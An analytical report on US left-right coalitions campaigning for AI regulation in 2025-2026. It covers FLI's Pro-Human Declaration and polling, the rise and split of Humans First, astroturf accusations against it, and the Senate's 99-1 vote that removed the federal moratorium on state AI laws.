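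That list is less well hidden than the article suggests. The event page lists about 100 people, including FLI staff and employees of the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, PauseAI US and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It is unclear whether FLI meant outsiders to see the page, and an entry does not prove that someone attended. It doesn't show their employer's support either, since neither the Civil Liberties Union nor Heritage is on the early list of endorsing organisations.

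Javorsky linked the speed of the agreement to the absence of both Big Tech and public scrutiny. This is plausible, because a union official can more easily try out a compromise with a Trump supporter when their own side isn't watching. Nguyen does not report why FLI kept the guests' identities from one another, but it meant that nobody could refuse to come because a rival was invited, or ask their own organisation beforehand whether they should share a room with Bannon's allies.

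FLI published the declaration's text and its endorsers, and named itself in the document. The drafts, the objections and the votes on most individual principles stayed private. Neither the press release nor the declaration states what the meeting cost or who paid for it. Union members can read in the published text what their union endorsed, but they would need the drafts to judge how far FLI steered the other participants.

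### The poll, the advertising and the release

FLI began advertising before it released the text. On 9 February 2026 it launched its "Protect What's Human" campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, more than it spent on media and outreach in all of 2025. The advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to Dawn, FLI said it chose these states because people there already felt AI's economic impact. All five also had Senate elections in November, although FLI, as a 501(c)(3), could not support any candidate.

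On 19 and 20 February, about three weeks after the meeting, the firm Tavern Research tested the principles on 1,004 likely voters. Javorsky says the aim was to check whether the campaigners had agreed on something that ordinary people wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred a future in which humans stay in charge and companies answer for harm, while 10% preferred fast development with few rules. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89% chose the first option, as did 73% of Trump's. The margin of error was 4.7 points.

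The 80% figure probably overstates support, because the preferred option bundled human control, children, relationships, privacy and accountability, and few people would object to the whole list. The results for single principles are more useful. For a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, 69% were in favor and 9% against, which leaves about 22% with no firm view.

FLI's press release also misreports the ranking. It puts human control first, at 83%, and protecting children from exploitation second, at 77%. In the published results, 85% agreed that humans should be able to override AI systems, and 83% agreed on both an off-switch and honest descriptions of what systems can do. Child protection was popular but ranked well below second.

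The release came on 4 March and contained another mistake. FLI had told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed, but the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity, and The Verge had to correct its article. The NBC News reporter disclosed a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from FLI. According to the disclosure, neither organisation had any input into the reporting.

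The early list of endorsers has hundreds of entries, but its length is a poor measure of the coalition's strength. It includes a travel agent and a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, and several organisations appear twice. A few large unions and religious bodies on the list matter more to a legislator than all the other endorsers combined.

### How the wording lets opponents sign

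Endorsers of the declaration "agree with the spirit" of its principles, so they can object to the wording of any of them. FLI alone signed the preamble, the most combative part of the document. It describes a "race to replace" people and an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity. Someone who finds this language overheated can still sign the principles.

Several principles address a concern of the left and a concern of the right together. "No Corporate Welfare" rules out exemptions from regulation, which progressives dislike, and government bailouts, which free-market conservatives dislike too. The statement calls for decisions about AI's role in society to have democratic support and rejects "unilateral corporate or government decree", which appeals both to people who distrust companies and to people who distrust Washington. It includes faith communities with friends and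 family among the relationships that AI should not supplant. It opposes monopolies because they concentrate power and because they hurt innovation and entrepreneurs.

Elsewhere the drafters set a goal without saying how to reach it. The benefits of AI "should be shared broadly", which a socialist can take to mean taxes on AI companies and a conservative, good jobs. The drafters also left out any mention of China, chip exports, data centres, union bargaining, racial bias or whether federal law should override state law. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic from the AI ethics side, signed despite the omission of racial bias.

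Some of the statement's proposals are specific enough to turn into bills, and people on the left and right signed it. Chatbots would have to pass tests for effects such as suicidal thoughts before release, as drugs do. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Executives would face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

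The ban on superintelligence is specific too, and it is the demand most likely to split such a coalition. The condition attached to it probably helped, because people who never want superintelligence and people who want it later, once it is safe, can both sign. Allen told NBC News that the signers ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites" like himself.

### What different signers mean by the same principle

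Signers rarely comment on individual clauses, but their public statements show what they hope to get from them. They want much the same rule on human control, for different reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, fears Big Tech's race to create AI smarter than humans. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, in FLI's release, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. An off-switch on powerful systems should suit both men.

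Child protection also unites people who want different solutions. Curi (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, quotes Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Garcia wants Congress to protect children from both social media and AI, and she would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. Weingarten pointed to an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about the technology. She presented it as the kind of solution that appears when Congress fails to act. Such an agreement can coexist with a law, but a company could cite it as proof that the law is unnecessary.

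The principle against monopolies leaves open a larger disagreement about how to avoid them. Ekō, a campaigning group that claims 23 million members, collects signatures for the declaration through its own petition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) presents the text as a fight against billionaires like Musk and Altman. Another version of the petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, sets a target of one million names and adds that AI "belongs to all of us". The Project Liberty Institute signed with a published reservation that the provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive "will need elaboration". Breaking up large companies, taxing them and putting AI under public ownership would all be ways to avoid monopolies, but a bill that chose one of them would probably lose some of the signers.

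The word "human" helps unite the signers, as "safety" does in other alliances. Toscano uses it in a religious and family sense, and Ekō uses it for ordinary people as opposed to the rich. Tegmark has stressed that superintelligence could by definition replace every human job. The alliance is close to what Andrew Critch called a conflationary alliance, in which members unite around a word but mean different things by it. However, the declaration also contains rules that the signers seem to understand in the same way.

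### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI brought the coalition together in public on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The announced speakers included Weingarten, Garcia, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic representative Greg Casar, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears, was also on the programme.

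Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders, and then Bannon, attacked the power of the tech industry and wanted tougher rules. They disagreed about China. Sanders called on Trump, who was due to meet President Xi Jinping the following week, to negotiate a treaty with him that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine" its entire AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party immediately, with no access to chips or American technology, and then turn to domestic rules.

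These demands are not strictly incompatible, since the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to it. But a treaty needs China's consent, and China might well ask for access to chips in return for a pause, which Bannon would refuse. The coalition avoided this argument in March because the declaration did not mention China, but anyone seriously trying to ban superintelligence would have to settle it.

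The two men also differed over who should act. Sanders and Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Sanders promised to introduce it the next week. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." That seems to conflict with the principle against unilateral government decree, which he had endorsed. He could reply that an elected president who slows down AI has public support, and the wording is loose enough to allow that reading.

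### What a signature commits anyone to

Signers of the declaration take on no legal duty and do not promise to support any particular bill. The Asilomar principles show how little such a statement can bind people. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but several people who endorsed the principles went on to lead the race that FLI now condemns.

Weingarten told Nguyen that "you start with a statement of principles" and then use the coalition to put pressure on the government. Her union alone could push lawmakers only so far on child safety, but they would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some political opponents joined in.

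There is some evidence that signers followed up, though most of it concerns publicity. Bannon spoke at the Assembly, and Weingarten, Garcia and Kim were on its programme. Ekō ran its petition. FLI found a Republican partner within days of the release. On 9 March it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companions. The plan was to create a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. The project fits the principles on children and mental health, but it involves only FLI and one state, and other signers could ignore it.

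The declaration leaves signers free to choose their own allies, so signing it does not commit a group to a mixed coalition. Humans First endorsed it and then relaunched itself as an organisation of grassroots conservatives, as the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports.

The bill from Sanders and Casar comes closest to a legislative test of the declaration's hardest principle. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, but she had already joined Sanders in opposing the federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Support from Blackburn or another Republican would be better evidence that the coalition can turn a shared principle into votes.

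## One mixed organisation or separate groups for left and right

Campaigning takes more effort than signing a statement because it requires staff, volunteers, donors and a name. The founders of a campaign can have left and right share these in one organisation, or build separate organisations that each speak to one side and ask for similar rules. Humans First, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started, tried the mixed form in public for less than two months in early 2026 and then split.

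### The case for each form

A mixed organisation is hard for politicians to dismiss as the other party's project. It also pays for only one office and has one list of demands, and its activists get to know people they would otherwise avoid. Alexander McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First, told a town hall that he had talked with people whose politics he did not share. "Let's fight it out on other issues not under the tyranny of Skynet," he said, referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

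The main argument for separate groups is trust. Amy Kremer, who led the right wing and now chairs Humans First, argues that activists achieve nothing if the people they work with don't trust them. "They don't like Donald Trump, and there's no way I wanted Kamala Harris," she said of the left. A separate group can also make demands that the other side would veto. Trump may be more willing to listen to a separate right-wing group, since he has a record of distrusting groups that are friendly with Democrats.

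Two groups with the same founders and similar goals can look like fronts for a single sponsor. Critics had already accused Humans First of being a front before it split, and they continued to do so afterwards.

### How Humans First began

The fullest account of the group's origins is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, from August 2026. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which connects the publication to one side of the dispute. The article still reports several facts that are awkward for Humans First.

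By May 2025, Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered AI for Steve Bannon's "War Room" show, was summing up his beliefs as "Humans First". His main worry is transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits. He never accepted that AI would bring collective ruin, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a social movement on. In 2025 he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the executive director and managing director of CAIS, and that summer they began to discuss a new organisation.

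In January 2026 Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked on special projects at CAIS, incorporated what became Humans First in California. They planned a mixed group from the start. In an early job advertisement, *Campaign and Strategy Director*, they promised a "bipartisan social movement" with both a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4) advocacy arm. The post paid up to $400,000, and its duties included anticipating anything that might upset the group's "balance or neutrality".

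CAIS staff also asked around for someone to lead the conservative half, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended Kremer. Both had been organisers in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Kremer later co-founded Women for Trump and helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. McCoy, her counterpart on the left, was a former Marine and climate campaigner who had helped organise events for Harris.

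### The town halls

Humans First launched in March with a series of town halls, beginning in Florida. The best-documented one took place in a church on Manhattan's Upper West Side. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* puts attendance at close to 75, while Spitfire News counted more than 50.

The evening was less politically mixed than the organisation. All three speakers had a background in left-wing organising, and the audience seemed to lean liberal. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. But the group's MAGA members were prominent on its social media accounts. So even before the split, Humans First was partly addressing the two sides separately.

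Its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from their largest investors. Left and right could both support that without agreeing on any regulation. A Florida bill requiring a parent's permission for children to use companion chatbots was more awkward. It would probably have required checks on users' ages, and according to Spitfire News, nearly everyone in the Manhattan audience raised a hand when asked if they were concerned about mass surveillance. The organisers mentioned their support for the bill only briefly.

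### Why it split

Half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", shared an essay that accused Humans First of secretly being a project of effective altruists. His post drew over 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling". A month after the meeting, Humans First announced it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer.

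Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the mixed group had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right have different vocabularies and work in completely different ways. Transformer argues that the attacks also played a significant role, because several of the critics had influence with Trump. Both explanations could be true. But a few weeks of town halls are too short a trial to show that left and right cannot share an organisation, especially when a senior White House official was attacking this one.

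The split also led Allen, who wanted the group to stay nonpartisan, to leave. Most of Kremer's new team were Trump loyalists. The Texas director, Cathy Latham, had signed alternate ballots certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020, and other recruits had worked on his campaigns or in his first administration. Few progressives would have agreed to work with them, but their loyalty to Trump was hard to question.

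### The letter to Trump

On Friday 15 May 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures, asking for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems before release. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's comparison of these systems with nuclear materials, which governments strictly control, and aircraft systems, which need certification. The letter listed dangers including help with designing bioweapons, breaking into critical infrastructure and manipulating financial markets.

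The demand went well beyond what the White House would accept. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models, but the letter's signatories wanted the law to require such access and to let the government refuse approval. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

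Reports mostly described the signers as Trump allies. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, around three dozen were church leaders, which would be more than half. Bannon and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies also signed. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of FLI. Established AI-safety groups therefore helped produce the letter, although their staff may also sincerely support the president.

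The signers did not get their way. On 21 May Trump made what The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* calls a "last-minute turnabout". Fortune (2026) reported that tech billionaires had convinced him to back off an executive order on AI. The next day FLI released a poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. FLI has an interest in such results, but they fit other polls of Republicans and suggest that the White House was more of an obstacle to the signers than Republican voters were.

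### From AI models to data centres

Humans First then turned to data centres, which were already a source of strong local anger. In July it held a "National Day of Protest". In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people demonstrated in wildfire smoke and heavy rain against a centre that the company CoreWeave plans to build. The local organiser, Renee Spaziani, learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. Progressives had emailed her beforehand because they worried about what else Humans First stood for.

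The protesters included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Humans First, a national group, had given up on mixing left and right, but the crowd was mixed because people had come about the data centre. The group had invited local groups to sign up for the day, and few of the protesters knew more about it than its name. One political consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated. These people were real and had their own grievance, but it would be hard to count them as the group's members.

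In September Kremer led a bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt". Parks (2026), in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*, reports her argument that Big Tech makes local communities pay for its infrastructure. Raju (2026), in *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*, reports that the tour reached Lincoln, Illinois, and notes that Trump has repeatedly backed building data centres. The tour also crossed key states in the midterm elections, and Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected it to complicate tight races for Republican candidates. The group behind the tour was now causing problems for Trump's party, although it had rebranded partly to win the trust of his circle.

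The group's platform, "America First AI Policy", followed in October. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that it included limits on exports and visas. Many progressives could accept the export controls, but the visa restrictions would have been very hard to get past McCoy's side of the old organisation. In this case, separation clearly gave the conservatives more freedom to set their own policy.

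### Where the left wing went

The left wing was meant to become a separate organisation. In May its founders published a job advert, *Executive Director*, for a leader to be paid $250,000 to $300,000 a year. They wrote that the new group came out of Humans First, which was "now the conservative arm". The director's job would be to win federal AI legislation between 2027 and 2030, and one of the core demands was to prevent superintelligent AI that could cause catastrophic harm. The founders mentioned "serious backers" but did not name them.

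A second advertisement, *Michigan Lead Organizer*, gives the reason for the split. Humans First had concluded that two grassroots organisations with similar goals, one for conservatives and one for progressives and liberals, were the fastest way to a federal law. The left-wing group described itself as "well-funded" and as a product of "the same founding team". Applicants still had to write to an address at Humans First.

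This makes the split look more like a division of labour than a falling-out. Transformer likewise suggests that the new arrangement differs little in practice from the old one, which had two wings in one organisation. In August the separation was still incomplete, and McCoy, who had helped with it, had left.

*Operations Director / Manager* (2026), posted on 13 August, advertised a job at an unnamed "new AI advocacy organization" that planned to launch publicly in late summer. It is probably the same group, because its three demands closely match those in the May advertisement and it too has a charity and an advocacy arm. In *Organizing Director*, it asked for a "populist orientation" and planned to organise through the 2028 elections. Neither of these later advertisements mentions Humans First. If this is the left wing, not naming Humans First as its parent was a poor decision, since the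 earlier advertisements make the connection easy to find. Its public name, its donors and whether it launched on schedule remain uncertain.

### The astroturf accusation

The essay Sacks shared was The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. He argues that EA struggles to appeal to conservatives because its donors are Bay Area progressives and its organisations look left-wing, so it needed a group that did not seem to come from EA. He says CAIS staff built one, recruited Allen to give it credibility on the right, and kept quiet about their day jobs. He calls the result a fake grassroots movement whose real purpose is to censor what AI systems can say.

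Other sources support much of the factual part. Transformer also reports that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated the group. Ornstein, one of its organisers, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated Humans First and given it an initial loan, which it would repay from donations. Schachtel adds that Zhang and Agarwal set up a companion lobbying entity two months after the first. That fits the early job advertisement, which described a plan for a charity with an affiliated 501(c)(4).

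He puts Coefficient Giving's support for CAIS at more than $12 million. Transformer reports over $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The two totals may cover different periods. CAIS had received a lot of Dustin Moskovitz's money before it lent anything to Humans First.

The claim about Allen is weaker. He told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and said he had worked on the subject for years. His slogan also seems to predate the organisation. CAIS rejected the charge too, writing on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". That is striking given its funding history, though accepting a donor's money doesn't prove that CAIS shares the donor's philosophy.

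The censorship claim has the least support. The essay identifies no Humans First proposal to restrict political speech, and the dangers named in the letter to Trump involved weapons, infrastructure and financial markets. Suspicion of CAIS also came from the opposite direction. Spitfire News recalled an older charge that CAIS and similar groups were a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies, which the groups disputed.

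Humans First disclosed its origins poorly, but it did not conceal them in the way that defines a front group. Schachtel points out that its website did not name the CAIS employees who founded it. But when the Spitfire News reporter asked about money at the town hall, an organiser said that CAIS had incubated the group, and Ornstein gave NBC the same answer. The organisers were honest when asked, but someone who attended a town hall and did not ask could have left without knowing about CAIS's role.

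In her defence, Kremer says that Humans First had already separated from CAIS when she joined, and that it has taken no money from Moskovitz. "I don't know who he is," she told the Washington Examiner. She may well be right that the two organisations were legally separate, since Humans First had existed as a corporation since January. But they were still connected in practice. CAIS employees had incorporated Humans First and looked for someone to fill her job, and a CAIS loan was paying at least some of its bills. Humans First had not repaid the loan by August.

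No record contradicts her on direct gifts from Moskovitz. She also said that he had not given to CAIS for several years. The large grants on record date from around 2023, which is consistent with her claim, but the totals above do not rule out later ones. Nobody outside CAIS can tell whether the money it lent originally came from Moskovitz or another donor.

Kremer declined to tell Transformer the size of the loan, which would help to settle how dependent Humans First was. The group did not answer a question about other funders, and CAIS did not comment. The terms of the loan also matter, because a lender that can demand repayment at any time has far more influence than one that has to wait. Knowing who sat on the board before and after April would also help. Some of this information should become available in 2027 in the group's first annual tax return, which would cover 2026.

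The group's conduct since April suggests that Kremer has real control. Visa restrictions and a bus tour against data centres are not obvious priorities for a research centre concerned about extinction, and she has hired mostly people like herself. The accusation that CAIS created Humans First to reach conservatives is well supported for early 2026, but there is much less evidence that CAIS still runs it.

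The group was still attacked after it rebranded as conservative. In June, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, noticed from the group's privacy policy that it used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, treated this as proof that the conservative branding was false. He also wrote that the group had retreated from its "America First" label to a "nonpartisan" one, but the nonpartisan label came first. The group could have kept using the platform from its nonpartisan phase. In July, Curtis (2026) repeated the charge of left-wing backing in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*.

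Schachtel also takes a side in this dispute. By August he was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and Transformer counts him among the "accelerationists", who want few limits on AI. That is a reason to check his claims, but several of them turn out to be accurate.

### Groups that chose differently

The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that started without an AI-safety parent organisation. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn traces it to a Signal chat group where a couple of dozen conservatives organised against the federal moratorium on state AI laws in summer 2025. They met that September and agreed on the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state laws only if it passed strong protections of its own. They then built an organisation with the AI entrepreneur Tim Estes to draw on existing social-conservative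 institutions. Critics would find it harder to call this group a front for AI-safety advocates, because its founders were already active on the right and already agreed with one another. However, Littlejohn's announcement names no donors.

Guardrails Alliance, a populist super PAC led by the progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, made the equivalent choice on the left. In a report by Blavity, Thomas speaks of stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector". A mixed organisation could not say this without losing its right wing. In October Guardrails Action, apparently a sister organisation, warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Guardrails can threaten Democrats credibly because its supporters are the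 voters and donors Democrats rely on, but it has little to offer a Republican who is undecided about AI.

The Alliance for Secure AI is a single organisation that ran different advertisements for left and right audiences. *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (The Hill, 2025) describes its first advertisements, a six-figure campaign in the Washington area in June 2025. The version for Fox News and Newsmax showed Musk putting the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity at 20%, then Bannon warning that tech workers would lose their jobs. The version for MSNBC and CNN showed Bernie Sanders and the podcaster Ezra Klein talking about lost jobs.

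Both versions predicted mass job losses, so they differed more in who delivered the message than in what it said. Using separate versions isn't deceptive as long as the group stands behind both, and it is much easier than running a mixed movement, because Fox and MSNBC viewers never have to meet. But advertising can't produce the volunteers and local leaders that a grassroots group needs, and Steinhauser has relied on others for those. He helped find Kremer for Humans First and signed its letter.

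Humans in Control is still attempting the harder version, a single organisation with volunteers from across the political spectrum. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026 as a paired 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4). Humans in Control's *Board Member* shows that Gates looked from the beginning for board members with contacts among both progressives and conservatives. The group uses a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders who recruit their own teams. It concentrates on states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates of both parties in person. It wants the next president to act on AI safeguards in early 2029, and it eventually wants an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

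This structure avoids one weakness of the original Humans First, which had a separate director for each wing, making it easier for the group to split between left and right. In Humans in Control, volunteers join the same teams under the same three principles: AI should help people and not replace them, companies and governments should answer for harm, and nobody should build AI that we cannot control. The group talks about jobs, data centres and child safety as well as catastrophe. It acknowledges that people may care about present harms without wanting to campaign on loss of control.

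In a post seeking volunteers and donors, Humans in Control reported that its message had appealed across party lines but that it still had work to do to build a politically diverse team. In August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, replaced Gates as executive director. Warnow has far more experience of grassroots organising than Gates, but he comes from the same climate movement as McCoy and Ornstein. A mixed group that hires mainly for grassroots organising experience may keep ending up with leaders from the left.

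## Winning votes from both parties in legislatures

Groups that cannot work together in one organisation can still lobby for the same vote. They usually visit different offices and give different reasons, because a conservative senator is unlikely to change his mind when Greenpeace objects to a bill. Much of the work is finding, for each undecided legislator, someone that legislator already trusts or fears.

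In California in 2024, AI-safety advocates relied mainly on Democrats. Their bill, SB 1047, applied only to very large and expensive AI models. Developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down. Several leading AI companies fought it. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. More Republican support would probably not have saved it, but in Congress, where majorities are narrow, a few Republicans can decide whether a bill passes.

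### The moratorium and its opponents

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". One provision barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the package, later admitted she had not known the provision was there.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but everything in it has to concern the budget. Senators therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving money from a $500 million infrastructure fund. Business associations defended the moratorium in a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), arguing that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 state and local AI bills that year and that companies would otherwise face a patchwork of rules.

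CalMatters (2025) reported that opponents of the federal moratorium on state AI laws ranged from the Teamsters union and the civil-rights group NAACP to the National Association of Evangelicals. Civil-rights and consumer groups rejected every version of the moratorium in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes the conservative opponents, including the Heritage Foundation and many Republican state officials. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports opposition from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties.

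### Which messenger carried which argument

Republican opponents of the moratorium took care to sound loyal to Trump. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and his former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other governors. According to Transformer, they endorsed his bill and his "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' power to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former school counsellor, wrote to Texas's US senators, Ted Cruz and John Cornyn. She thought the moratorium would undo a law Texas had just passed to protect children from AI.

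Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with contacts in the White House, told Steve Bannon's audience that AI companies would be free to ignore laws in Florida and Texas against censoring conservatives. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a watchdog critical of large technology companies, collected his remarks and those of other Republicans in a briefing on 25 June. The briefing let the group present the conservative case to Republicans without making the case itself.

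AI-safety groups also worked largely through other people. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter from 260 state legislators, of whom 130 were Republicans, 129 Democrats and one an independent. Encode, several child-safety groups and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, helped to organise it. The first two signatories were a Democrat and Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican whom Trump had praised a month earlier for supporting a law against sexual deepfakes.

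ARI held a separate press conference for Republicans only. MacKenzie, in *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*, lists eight state legislators who took part, including Doug Fiefia of Utah, and says ARI had helped gather over 25,000 voter petitions. A larger petition, run by ARI with consumer and child-safety groups, had passed 60,000 names by mid-June, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025).

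Encode AI (2025) also led more than 140 organisations in a letter about online harms, especially to children. The Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn has the letter on her Senate website, so it at least reached the senator who turned out to matter most. The Alliance for Secure AI probably acted too late to affect the vote, because its advertisements started only the day before, on 30 June. The Hill noted that the advertisements' clip of Musk on killer robots came from a podcast by Cruz, the moratorium's chief backer in the Senate.

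Hardly anyone in this campaign talked about extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about it a great deal, wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that the decisive opposition came from Republicans who feared Big Tech and cared about children, copyright and bias against conservatives. He argued that people who oppose a bad bill can honestly point out all its faults, including those that are not their main concern, but that people who want to pass a good bill should give their real reasons. One reader drew a more cynical lesson, that campaigners should fill a bill with things their allies want and make whatever arguments are politically useful.

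Mowshowitz's distinction seems right, but it is harder to apply to a group than to one writer. Encode had worked on deepfakes for some time, so it could warn senators about them sincerely. The same warning would have been less convincing from an organisation that had worked only on extinction risk.

### The compromise and the vote

Blackburn opposed the moratorium because she wanted to protect children and Nashville's music industry. On 18 June she joined an online discussion with the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states. On 29 June she made a deal with Cruz under which the moratorium would last five years and states could still enforce laws on matters such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness.

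The exemption covered such laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to the text quoted in Reason. The Institute for Law and AI warned that this condition would lead to lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute disagreed and thought the exemption was broad.

More than 130 organisations wrote to the Senate the next day. They argued that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design, so Tennessee's protection for musicians would probably fail the test. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, fairly describe the signatories as mostly left-leaning, but the Institute for Family Studies and a conservative Christian group from Arizona also signed, as did the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

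*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, by Nguyen, describes the pressure from the right. On Monday morning Davis told Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original, and they spent much of the day attacking it on air. Davis claims that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn and promised that his audience would support her if she withdrew. At about eight that evening she announced that the text was unacceptable, and an hour later she and Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 at around four in the morning on 1 July.

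PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". He did not mention the Republican governors and legislators who opposed the ban. His omission suggests why their opposition was useful. Without it, he could have attributed the whole campaign to those he named.

### What the coalition caused

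The moratorium's defeat was closer than the 99 votes against it suggest. Chilson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that once Republican leaders knew they had lost, they staged a nearly unanimous vote to reunite their party. He calls the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis, who had taken little part in the dispute, voted to keep it, possibly by mistake.

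The party split in the Senate supports Chilson. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats, with their independent allies, held 47. If all the Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans, because an amendment fails on a tie. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were already opposed to the moratorium. Susan Collins signed on after Blackburn changed sides, and Transformer also counts Ron Johnson among the rebels. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the vote could have gone either way. Cruz was more certain, saying in WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* that it could have "passed easily".

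It is less clear who changed Blackburn's mind. Bannon takes the credit, and FLI's chief lobbyist, Jason Van Beek, told Nguyen that events went basically as Bannon and Davis described them. Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon persuaded her. She had her own reasons to withdraw, since lawyers and child-safety groups were telling her the exemption would not work. The letters and phone calls arrived on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects. But she changed her mind within a day of making the deal, so it is hard to believe the pressure had no effect.

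Trump's silence also mattered. Cruz said the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists expected Trump to endorse it publicly at about one in the morning, but he never did. Davis says he had texted Trump asking him to stay neutral, but only Trump could say whether that was the reason.

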